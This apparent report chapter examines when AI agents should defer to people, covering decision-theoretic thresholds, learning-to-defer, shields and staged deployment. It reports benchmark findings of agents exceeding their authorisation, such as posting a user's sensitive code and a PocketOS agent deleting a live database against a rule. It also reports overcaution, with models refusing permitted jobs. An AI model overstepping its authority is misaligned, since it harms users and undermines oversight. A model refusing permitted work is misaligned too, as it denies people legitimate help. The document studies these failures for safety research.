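Petrov had reasons from outside the warning system to doubt its reports. An AI agent needs a way to recognise when its own judgment isn't good enough, so that it can *defer*, which means handing the decision to a person or another system.

The simplest rule for when to defer compares two costs. An agent should act alone only if

*p* × *L* < *c*,

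where *p* is the chance that its action is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is wrong, and *c* is the cost of asking. Suppose that burning out a power line would cost $1,000,000, and that asking an engineer takes $100 of her time. The agent should then act alone only if its chance of error is below 100/1,000,000, or one in 10,000.

Ordinary confidence scores are hard to check that precisely. By the rule of three, testers would need about 30,000 error-free decisions made at a reported confidence of 99.99% to show that the agent errs less than once in 10,000 decisions at that level. An agent that reports 99.99% confidence but is right only 99.9% of the time accepts an expected loss of $1,000 each time it saves $100 by not asking.

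### Chow's rule and learning to defer

The rule is much older than AI agents. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, and gave separate weights to misreading a character, rejecting it and reading it correctly. In the usual modern version, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of *c*. The machine should answer only if the probability that its best answer is correct is above 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, that probability must be above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the machine doesn't need to distinguish 88% from 96%, because it would answer either way. In the grid example, *c* is 0.0001, so Chow's rule gives the same threshold of 99.99%.

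Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in the probabilities worsen the trade-off between mistakes and abstentions, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. An electricity company could similarly set a stricter threshold for the kinds of command where its agent's confidence has been least reliable.

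Chow's rule also ignores what happens after the machine rejects a case. The person who receives it may be even more likely to get it wrong. A newer approach, called *learning to defer*, takes this into account by training a model on a person's past decisions as well as on the correct answers. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when only errors count, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. If asking also costs something, the agent should defer when

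*p* × *L* > *q* × *L* + *c*,

where *q* is the person's chance of error. Suppose the agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong about the power line, an expected loss of $1,000. If the engineer errs once in 5,000 such cases, asking her reduces the expected cost to $300, including her time. If she errs once in 500, asking raises it to $2,100, and the agent should go ahead although it is unsure.

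The engineer may also know things that the agent doesn't, such as what the line looked like last week. The agent can't see this information, but it can use past cases to learn when her answers tend to be better than its own.

Learning to defer can also change what the model learns. Mozannar and Sontag describe a model too simple to fit two groups of cases at once. If it is trained without taking the expert into account, it does badly on both. If the expert already handles one group perfectly, the model should learn the other group and hand over the rest. In experiments reported in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), models that learned to defer were more accurate than models that learned only to reject, for any given share of cases handed over.

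### Why novelty breaks these rules

Both approaches need estimates of how often the agent or the engineer errs in cases like the present one. In a situation without precedent, no such cases exist, but the model still produces a number.

A model's confidence can be high for a bad reason. Suppose a model has learned that a line with no spare capacity has an even chance of holding, and that each 10 MW of spare capacity multiplies the odds by nine. With 10 MW to spare, it gives the line a 90% chance of holding. Then the meter on a fully loaded 100 MW line fails in a way that never occurred in training, and reads zero. The line now appears to have 100 MW to spare, and the model puts the odds of its holding at more than three billion to one. The model is far more confident than it ever was about a working line, because the faulty reading is so far from the borderline cases it learned from.

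An agent's stated confidence is also a weak guide over a long task. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, recorded four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. That confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps, when an agent may be furthest from anything it has checked.

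Even if an agent's confidence at each step is accurate, that isn't enough to calculate the chance that the whole task will succeed, because the errors may not be independent. If an agent is right 90% of the time at each of two steps, its chance of getting both right could be anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on how often the errors coincide. Lin and colleagues found that errors in real runs are linked.

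### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

One remedy is to test separately whether a situation is unfamiliar, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. A simple test measures the distance between the current input and the nearest one the agent has learned from, and the agent asks if that distance is too large. Another method trains several models separately and treats disagreement between them as a warning. A distance test would probably detect the failed meter, since a reading of zero on a busy evening is far from anything in the records.

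These tests detect only differences that appear in the data. If nobody recorded the wear on a power line, its readings look just like those of a line in good condition, so neither test would raise a warning.

Designers also have to decide which differences from past situations should make an agent defer. The commands to delete a test database and a live one may differ by a single word, while two harmless commands can look completely different. A power grid's readings never repeat exactly, so every situation is slightly new. An agent that deferred over small differences would ask for guidance on ordinary days, while one that deferred only over large differences would miss some dangerous cases.

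Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose that an agent decide whether to pause based on the operation it is about to carry out, instead of its general confidence. The agent should stop if a required detail is missing, if it can't confirm the state of the system, or if it is about to make a serious commitment that nobody has explicitly approved. It then asks for the missing detail, makes one limited check, or requests approval. If loading a line required a recent inspection record, a missing record would stop the agent even if every reading looked normal. This works in new situations as long as the requirement still applies, but someone must have thought of the requirement beforehand. Before 2024, for example, few people would have listed immune evasion as a reason to stop work on mirror bacteria.

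### Pessimism as a protection against unlisted disasters

Theorists have tried to show that an agent could avoid even disasters that nobody listed. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent with a mentor, who is either a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent begins with a vast collection of *world-models*, which are complete hypotheses about how its actions affect what it observes and how much reward it receives. It updates their probabilities as evidence comes in, and at each step does the following:

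1. It keeps the most probable world-models until together they account for more than a fixed share of its belief, *β*, such as 99%.
2. It judges each plan by the expected reward under the least favourable of these models, and prefers the plan whose worst case is best.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do. If the mentor would do better than the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst case of zero, the mentor chooses the action.

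Their main safety theorem concerns any event that has not yet happened, such as the destruction of a line. As *β* approaches 1, the chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time by its own choice approaches zero.

The proof uses a second model that is identical to the true world until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. Until then, no observation can distinguish the two, so the second model never loses probability relative to the truth. If *β* is high enough, this model always stays among those the agent considers. Any action that would cause the event then has a worst case of zero, so the agent prefers another action or, if there is none, defers.

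The chance of failure is at most (1 − *β*)/*w*, where *w* is the probability the agent initially assigned to the twin. If *w* is one in a million and the designers want a failure chance below one in 10,000, the agent can ignore only one part in ten billion of its belief. Nobody can calculate *w* for a disaster nobody has imagined, so designers can't know whether they have set *β* high enough for it.

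Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its chance of deferring approaches zero. They assume that the true world is among the agent's models, and that a program could recognise the event within certain limits of time and memory. They don't say how many steps the agent needs to learn enough, and nobody could run the agent with a realistic collection of models. The theorem also does not cover disasters that the mentor causes.

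### When an agent must either keep asking or fail

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study whether an agent can gradually stop asking for help without causing a catastrophe, which they define as any irreparable harm. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or has a mentor show it the right action. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and multiplying these chances gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period. The agent never observes these chances, so it can learn only by asking the mentor.

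They assume the agent can apply advice to similar situations, which they call *local generalization*. If it uses the mentor's answer from situation *x*′ in situation *x*, the added risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

Even so, the first theorem shows that for any algorithm whose rate of asking the mentor falls to zero, there are problems in which catastrophe becomes almost certain over time, although the mentor would certainly avoid it. No algorithm can avoid both constant asking and catastrophe in every such problem.

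The proof divides the situations into many sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and the agent can't use an answer about one section to learn about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the agent faces a million random situations but asks 1,000 times. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. With the constant set at 1, each wrong guess adds a one-in-40,000 risk of catastrophe on average. After about 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent has roughly a one-in-77,000 chance of having avoided catastrophe.

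Their positive theorem also requires the mentor's policy to come from a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn. The usual measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations in which the policies can produce every possible combination of two actions. Policies of the form "reduce the load above a certain temperature" have a VC dimension of 1. At any one temperature, some of them reduce the load and others don't, but none reduces it on a cool day and leaves it alone on a hot one. In the negative theorem, the safe action can switch independently in every section, so the mentor's policy isn't limited to a simple set.

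If the VC dimension is finite and no adversary picks the exact situations, an agent can become almost as safe as its mentor while asking a shrinking share of the time. With a stricter limit on the policies, this holds even against an adversary. The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weight of policies that don't match the answers. It also asks whenever the mentor has never recommended the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation. The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity test limits how dangerous each one can be. The rest of the proof shows that the similarity test doesn't produce too many questions.

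The guarantee is weak when situations are complicated. If one number describes each situation, the limit on questions grows roughly as *T*^(5/6), where *T* is the number of steps. That is about 100,000 questions in a million steps, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If each situation takes ten numbers to describe, the limit is about 720,000. A power grid has thousands of readings, though an agent might be able to summarise them in a few numbers that matter.

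The guarantee also compares the agent only with its mentor. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid a use if no such mentor exists.

### Early steps that nobody can undo

An agent should ask at a lower chance of error when its action is irreversible. In the example of the $1,000,000 loss, suppose there is a 90% chance that someone notices the error in time to reverse it for $1,000. An error then costs $100,900 on average, and the agent should act alone if its chance of error is below about one in 1,000. If nobody can reverse the action, the threshold goes back to one in 10,000.

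Asking before acting, rather than later, tends to matter most early in a task. Suppose an agent replacing a substation's control software erases the old settings at its second step, then discovers at the seventh that the new software needs them. Asking an engineer before the second step would have saved the settings, but by the seventh they can't be recovered. The agent also knew less about the job when it erased them than it did later. It could often avoid having to ask by doing the reversible steps first or by making a copy.

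In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with a choice they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell in advance which is which, so it has to guess unless it can ask for help. Some standard measures of learning would still count an agent in Hell as a success, because no action available there is better than any other.

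They instead compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an early mistake still counts against the agent. They prove that, by this measure, an agent can come close to its mentor's average reward while asking for help less and less often, even if some actions are irreversible. The proof again needs local generalization and a learnable policy. The result improves on the earlier one because the agent now has to do useful work as well as avoid catastrophe.

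### Objections to deferral

Deferring to a person can help even when she knows no more than the agent, because she may be able to find something out. This matters most in a new situation, where the engineer has no relevant experience either. When her opinion alone would add little, the agent can ask her to investigate, for example by sending someone to look at the line.

How the agent asks for help also matters. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who only watches for trouble may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even one the mentor would never have carried out. Their agent therefore lets the mentor choose the action instead of asking for approval of its own plan. An engineer who has to say what she would do may also think harder than one who only has to click "approve", though she will need more time.

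Sometimes an agent has no time to defer. The Patriot crew had about a minute, and the cascade in Spain and Portugal took about 90 seconds. Both theorems assume a mentor who answers immediately, so they don't apply to such cases.

Waiting can do harm, so the cost of asking has to include the expected loss from delay. If a ten-minute delay brings a one-in-1,000 chance of the same $1,000,000 loss, asking costs $1,100 instead of $100. The agent should then act alone if its chance of error is below about one in 900. In Ohio in 2003, each minute spent consulting would have made it harder to save the rest of the grid.

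Constant asking also defeats the purpose of delegation. At 10,000 decisions a year, asking about every one costs $1,000,000, which is worthwhile only if it prevents at least one such accident a year. Approval fatigue may also mean that asking an engineer about trivial matters makes her answer to the next serious question less reliable. In Yan's experiment, people who judged every action caught about 60% of errors. If the engineer prevents only 60% of the agent's errors, asking her is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above one in 6,000.

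### Safe default actions

Designers can partly answer the objections about time by choosing in advance what the agent does while it waits for a reply and if none comes. This default should be an action that rarely does serious harm, even if it is seldom the best one.

| Setting | Possible default | When the default is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Delete nothing | The disk is nearly full and the service is about to stop |
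| Power grid | Keep the present settings | Lines are already overloading |
| Trading | Send no new orders | The firm holds a large position that is losing money |
| Air defence | Hold fire | A real missile is approaching |

Waiting by default works best for databases, since an agent can almost always leave the data alone for an hour. If the PocketOS agent had stopped at the credential mismatch and waited for a reply, the company would have lost some time on a routine task. In a power grid emergency, doing nothing can be the mistake, as it was for FirstEnergy's operators. Designers might need a second default for emergencies, such as disconnecting customers that engineers have chosen in advance.

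A default also relies on the agent to recognise that it should stop. An agent that confidently misreads the situation won't use the default, so designers may want a separate device that triggers the default when a meter reading crosses a limit.

Defaults that are safe for one machine can be dangerous when many machines use them, as with the generators that disconnected themselves in Spain. If every agent on a grid responded to an unfamiliar reading by disconnecting its equipment, an event that gave them all unfamiliar readings could cause a blackout. Grid engineers would have to test the defaults together, and might stagger them so that the agents don't all respond at once.

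## Whether today's agents ask before they act

In 2026, several research groups tested whether agents stop and ask at the right times. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested this both by having models judge a proposed action and by having them carry out the task themselves.

### Judging a proposed action

The benchmark has 156 short scenarios about everyday work, such as managing files, calendars and purchases. Each includes a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Ten models from five families answered every scenario five times.

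Most of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs whose two versions are meant to differ in a single feature. That feature is whether the user asked for the action, how high the stakes are, whether the user can undo the action, or whether other people will see the result, with twelve pairs for each. In one pair, a user tells an agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. In one version the agent would move a thumbnail image to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days. In the other it would delete the same image permanently.

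Three computer-science students independently labelled the scenarios to provide a human standard. All three chose the same response in 79 scenarios, two agreed in another 70, and all three differed in the remaining seven. Each student agreed with the other two on only 74% to 80% of scenarios. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, matched the majority 73.4% of the time, so by this measure it did about as well as a fourth student might.

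But a high score doesn't show that a model responds to what matters in a scenario. Pochampally wrote a three-line keyword rule: ask for information if the text contains certain phrases, ask for permission if it contains certain risk words, and otherwise act. The rule agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models. Yet its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19%), while the models responded to between 46% and 71% of them. The comparison isn't fair, because Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, but it does show that keywords alone can produce a high score. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the top score, but its rate of acting didn't change in any of the 12 pairs that raised the stakes.

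The models' rate of acting depended most on whether the user had asked for the action. It fell by 78 to 100 percentage points when the instruction no longer covered the action, while the students' votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%. Making an action irreversible lowered the models' rate of acting by 17 to 63 points. That range is less certain, because 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility also changed something else by accident, and the evidence for each feature comes from only three kinds of situation.

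The wording of the question also affected whether models acted. Pochampally presented 48 scenarios in five formats that meant the same thing. Changing the format shifted the rate of acting by at most 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by up to 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. A company that tests an agent with one wording could get a very different result with another.

### Carrying out the task

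Pochampally then gave the models the same 48 scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and no proposed action to judge. The agent could always ask the user a question. All ten models asked for permission less often when judging became acting. These are five of them:

| Model | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
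| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

The experiment doesn't explain the drop, because several things changed at once. Only the judging prompt mentioned permission. An agent that chooses its own action may also choose one that needs no permission, such as moving the file to the Trash. Such choices probably explain only part of the drop, because the models used the proposed tool in 60% to 84% of runs, and two reviewers estimated that about 95% of those calls did what the proposed action would have done.

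Explicit rules made a large difference. When Pochampally gave three of the models a written policy that settled whether to act or ask, they chose correctly 97.3% to 100% of the time. All six errors were unnecessary questions. The models' difficulty therefore seems to be working out what a vague instruction permits. However, these were short, single decisions, and the PocketOS agent deleted the database despite a written rule against destructive commands.

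### Acting without permission

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built AuthorizationBench, a larger test of agents at work. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, turned each into a task, and created 242 variations. For every task, they specified the instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions go beyond the request. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent finds the right fix but also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

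The test environment deliberately left unauthorised actions possible, and a simulated user answered if the agent asked. Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort, each in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 24 configurations. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. A language model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its verdicts on authority.

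Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. That holds only if the user's tasks resemble those in the test, which all derive from cases where an agent had already overstepped. The rate in ordinary work could be much lower. The rate on the test's own tasks could also be higher than measured, because the test counts only the unauthorised actions that the researchers listed in advance. An agent can exceed its authority without harming anyone, so an operator can't use the measured 19.2% as *p*, the chance of a harmful wrong action.

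The comparisons within the test are more informative than the overall rate:

- More reasoning effort made almost no difference (19.1% compared with 19.3%).
- In 87 matched pairs, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions for them to find (17.6%).
- Agents were about as likely to overstep when the action would do direct harm (17.9%) as when it wouldn't (20.8%). The difference was not statistically significant.
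- Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest.

The last result suggests that asking helps but doesn't prove it. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of work, but they didn't randomly assign agents to ask, so agents may ask more often in tasks where the limit is easy to see.

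Two other benchmarks from 2026, UnderSpecBench and OverEager, also found that coding agents often go beyond vague instructions, according to Pochampally.

### Holding up authorised work

Agents can also stop when they should carry on. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) created several versions of the same job, including one that looks risky but is permitted and one that looks routine but is forbidden. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the forbidden actions but completed only 28.7% of the permitted jobs. Claude Opus 4.8 blocked 99.9% and completed 40.4%.

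Some of these failures could come from a lack of skill, but misplaced caution probably explains most of those by one open model, Qwen3.8-27B. An "uncensored" version of the model completed 90.2% of the permitted jobs, compared with 37.1% for the ordinary version. The uncensored version also blocked only 66.4% of forbidden actions, compared with 97.4% for the ordinary version. On SteerBench-Work, another benchmark that Pochampally describes, models also wrongly held up authorised work far more often than they wrongly allowed unsafe work.

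These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose agents overstepped in about a fifth of runs, probably because the forbidden actions were different. Yang and colleagues disguised harmful requests, such as cybercrime, whereas many of the forbidden actions in AuthorizationBench look helpful, like archiving emails when the user asked only for suggestions. Models may be much better at recognising signs of wrongdoing than at recognising the limits of a request. If so, the same agent at an electricity company might refuse an authorised emergency disconnection because it looks like sabotage, and also tidy up relay settings that nobody asked it to change.

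### Missing permission, missing information and new situations

An agent can have permission for an action and still lack a fact it needs. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair, while in the other a single change means it should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

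Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5%. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should stop. They were hardly more careful on tasks that involved changing something than on tasks that involved only reading. All these models are now at least a generation old, but among them, the models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at judging when to stop.

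Many failures came from acting too early. Some agents, told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, cancelled first and only then found that they couldn't rebook. Others ignored evidence they already had, and when the reason to stop emerged during the task, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had shown it to the agent.

A third ability matters for honest mistakes, which is noticing that a situation is unlike anything the agent has dealt with before. The grid agent shows how the three differ:

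| What the agent must notice | Example on the grid | What it should do | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing permission | It knows that disconnecting a district would prevent an overload, but nobody has authorised it | Ask for approval | Pochampally; Zhang and colleagues; Yang and colleagues |
| Missing information | It may load the line, but the inspection record is blank | Ask for the record or check the line | Liu and colleagues; Pochampally, in 12 scenarios |
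| An unprecedented situation | It has permission and a full set of readings, but they come from a kind of fault that nobody has seen | Hand over to someone who can investigate | None of these four |

An agent that succeeds at the first two may still fail at the third. It can learn to look for a blank field or a missing approval, but an unprecedented fault may produce neither. Of the eight reasons for stopping that Liu and colleagues tested, conflicting evidence is the closest to this case, since a new kind of fault may first appear as readings that disagree. It was also the hardest of the eight, and models handled both versions correctly only 28% of the time.

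A proper test would give the agent full permission and all the usual readings, then introduce a kind of fault that was absent from its training. This is hard to arrange because few people know everything a language model was trained on. Researchers could invent a machine with its own rules, let the agent practise on it, and then break it in a new way.

An agent's confidence may not reveal that it is out of its depth. In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) studied small, fast models that choose commands in the video game *Doom*. One model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an overall score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but within each type of situation the score fell to 0.52. The model was confident about fights, which it usually got right, and unsure about when to leave, which it always got wrong. Its confidence reflected which types of situation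 it was bad at, and might not be low in a new type that it also handled badly. A single overall score for discrimination, like those in the Princeton study, can hide such a drop within situation types.

### Methods that improve the decision to ask

The easiest method is to write the rules down, since models followed explicit policies well in Pochampally's test, but someone has to foresee each case. Pochampally also found that the way an agent phrased its question affected whether it acted on the answer. When an agent asked a simple permission question and the user said yes, it went ahead 97.5% of the time. When it asked about timing, it acted on a "yes" only a third of the time, because "yes" didn't answer the question.

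The harness, which is the software around a model, also affects how often an agent oversteps. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs with OpenAI's harness and 18.9% with Anthropic's. An operator who changes the harness should therefore test the agent again.

Yang and colleagues trained a separate model to correct an agent's reasoning just before each action. If the agent is about to do something forbidden, or to refuse something permitted, this model rewrites the agent's latest thought and the agent chooses again. On average across ten configurations, this raised the completion rate for permitted jobs that looked risky by 18.2 percentage points, and the blocking rate for forbidden jobs that looked routine by 5.4 points. Without this training, the same model also made GPT-5.5 complete more permitted jobs, but it let through many more forbidden actions.

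The method requires a second model to run before every action. With GPT-5.5, it doubled completion of the permitted jobs to 57.8%, but it also raised the share of unsafe runs across all versions of the jobs from 0.6% to 4.5%. That could be a good trade for office work but a terrible one for a power grid. The method also teaches agents when to act and when to stop, but it doesn't teach them to ask.

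Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose that an agent pause when an operation's requirements are unmet. They tested this in what they call a preliminary evaluation, using 144 scenarios and models from seven families. When software enforced the pauses, the system blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, so even at best about one in eleven got through. Agents remained usable in 75% to 92% of the scenarios where they had permission.

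Training models directly to ask questions has been tested less on long tasks. Liu and colleagues mention AskBench, which uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach models when to ask for clarification. It focuses on questions asked before the work begins, so it may not help with problems an agent discovers halfway through.

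## Safeguards outside the agent

An agent that doesn't recognise its own mistake won't stop to ask about it, so something else has to prevent the harm. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping AI systems out of the most dangerous decisions, checking every action before it takes effect, or introducing a system in stages, where the stakes justify it. The PocketOS deletion suggests another safeguard, which is making sure that somebody can undo what the agent does.

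### Keeping agents out of extreme-stakes decisions

A ban works even if nobody knows how the agent might go wrong, because an agent that can't launch missiles can't launch one by mistake. In the formula for yearly risk, a ban sets *N*, the number of decisions of the banned kind, to zero.

Someone has to identify the dangerous decisions in advance, and some are hard to foresee. Launching a nuclear weapon is an obvious one, and the leaders of the United States and China have affirmed that people should keep control of it. But before 2024, few people would have thought to include work on mirror bacteria.

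Banning an agent from making a decision doesn't stop it from giving advice about that decision, such as draft settings for protective relays. To close this gap, an operator would have to ask what the human decision-makers rely on and whether they could check it another way.

A written rule doesn't remove access either. PocketOS's agent was doing a routine task in a test environment, but it found a key that worked on live data. A utility that forbids agents to switch power lines should therefore make sure they can't reach any credential that would let them do it.

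Banning agents from dangerous settings leaves the decisions to people, who also make fatal mistakes, as the Patriot crews did. Bans would sacrifice few of the agents' benefits if such settings are as rare as Shah and colleagues think. If they are common, bans will sacrifice much more, and companies and governments will be tempted to make exceptions.

### How a shield works

A *shield* is a separate check that blocks any action not verified as safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to build one automatically for agents that learn by trial and error. In one example, the agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to save energy.

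1. Engineers write down what must never happen. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds, to limit wear.
2. They describe the limits of how the surroundings can behave. Between 0 and 1 litres a second flow out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open.
3. A program treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings make the worst moves that the description allows. It works out the states from which the agent can always avoid the forbidden outcomes.
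4. While the agent runs, the shield allows any action that is certain to lead to another of these safe states, and blocks the rest.

The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. In the second arrangement, the agent can rank several actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. If none of them is safe, the shield substitutes another action.

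The third step lets the shield account for what could happen next. A simple alarm at 99 litres would come too late if the valve had just opened and had to stay open. The shield blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second could add 6 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge.

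The shield is proven to prevent the forbidden outcomes as long as the agent's surroundings behave as described. It is also proven to block an action only if allowing it could lead to a forbidden outcome. Neither proof depends on how the agent makes its choices, so in principle a shield could protect against a language model's mistakes too.

The surroundings of a language-model agent are much harder to describe than the water tank, which already produces a game with 602 states. Nobody has a comparable description of everything a coding agent can do from a command line. A realistic shield for a language-model agent would cover a few dangerous commands, such as those that delete a database or switch a power line.

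Researchers are still developing shielding. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) is part of the work on shields that guarantee safety with some probability rather than with certainty. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites other shields for agents that see only part of their surroundings or don't know how those surroundings behave.

### Google's data-centre cooling

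Shah and colleagues' example of a shield in real use is the AI system that cools some of Google's data centres. Gamble and Gao describe the system in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how possible changes to the cooling would affect energy use. The system discards actions it has low confidence in, then picks the most efficient ones that satisfy the operators' safety limits.

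The AI system runs in the cloud and sends instructions to the data centre, where a local control system checks them against its own limits before carrying them out. If the AI system still breaks a limit, control passes smoothly to a neutral state. The rules that previously ran the cooling remain available as a backup, and operators can take over at any time.

According to Gamble and Gao, who work for the companies that built the system, it was saving about 30% of the cooling energy on average after a few months. They don't report how often the local check blocked an instruction, so we can't tell how much it was needed.

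Cooling is also an easy case because a building usually warms up slowly enough for people to respond, and the old rules can safely replace the agent. A grid operator can't count on having time to respond or a safe fallback in an emergency, when lines may fail within seconds and keeping the present settings can be dangerous.

### When the shield's model is wrong

A shield can approve an unsafe action if its model of what is safe is wrong. Suppose the inlet valve on the water tank wears out and lets in 3 litres a second instead of 2. The agent opens the valve when the tank holds 93 litres, and the shield approves because its model allows for at most 6 more litres. Three seconds later, 9 litres have flowed in and the tank has overflowed. The agent and the shield made the same mistake because neither had information about the worn valve.

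Once the surroundings stop matching the description, the original design treats every action as safe. The shield only has to work where the description holds, so the game counts a mismatch as a win for the agent. For real equipment, engineers would do better to treat a mismatch as an alarm and switch to a simple fallback, much as Google's system does when it breaks a limit.

A shield that relies on an out-of-date rating for a worn power line can approve a load that the line can no longer carry safely. A second layer of checks helps only if it uses a different source of information. In a data centre, for example, two layers that read the same broken thermometer could both approve an instruction that overheats the servers.

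One remedy is to measure the danger directly, for example with a temperature sensor on the line. Another is to leave a margin for error. If the shield limited every 100 MW line to 75 MW, a line that could now carry only 80 MW would not be overloaded. But the utility would give up a quarter of the capacity of its healthy lines, which it might need on a cold evening.

### Deployment in stages

If nobody knows which facts are missing from the model, an operator can try to discover them while mistakes still do little harm. Shah and colleagues recommend testing a system in settings with gradually higher stakes and fixing problems before each increase. Google did this with its cooling system. In 2016 the system only made recommendations, which operators checked and carried out. Two years later it controlled the cooling directly, but within narrow limits that Google planned to widen as the technology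 matured.

Gradually expanding an agent's authority works as a safeguard only if people will notice and can survive its early mistakes, and someone has the power to halt the expansion. In October 2023, for example, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car then pulled over, which is normally a safe default, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's permits within weeks, while its fleet was still small.

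Waymo's self-driving cars provide the best evidence on whether staged deployment works. The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or worse.

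Insurance claims are useful confirmation of the crash counts because they come from other people who say they suffered a loss, although claims depend on who was to blame and crash counts do not. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than the general driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% against a tougher comparison, newer cars with driver-assistance features.

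Waymo's own figures cover about 271 million miles in five urban areas through June 2026. The company reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. It also reports 357 fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, an 82% reduction, which implies about 78 instead of 435.

Death rates take much longer to compare. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance. By luck alone, average drivers would have a 5% chance of causing no deaths over that distance and about a 20% chance of causing at most one. At least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo car. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an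 empty Waymo car. Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so it includes crashes like this one.

The peer-reviewed study didn't test deaths separately because there were too few miles to do so, and Waymo's figures combine deaths with serious injuries. Cars that prevent so many serious injuries probably don't cause more deaths, but the kinds of crash have changed along with the rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction over the 56.7 million miles was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The share of crashes that are fatal may therefore have changed too.

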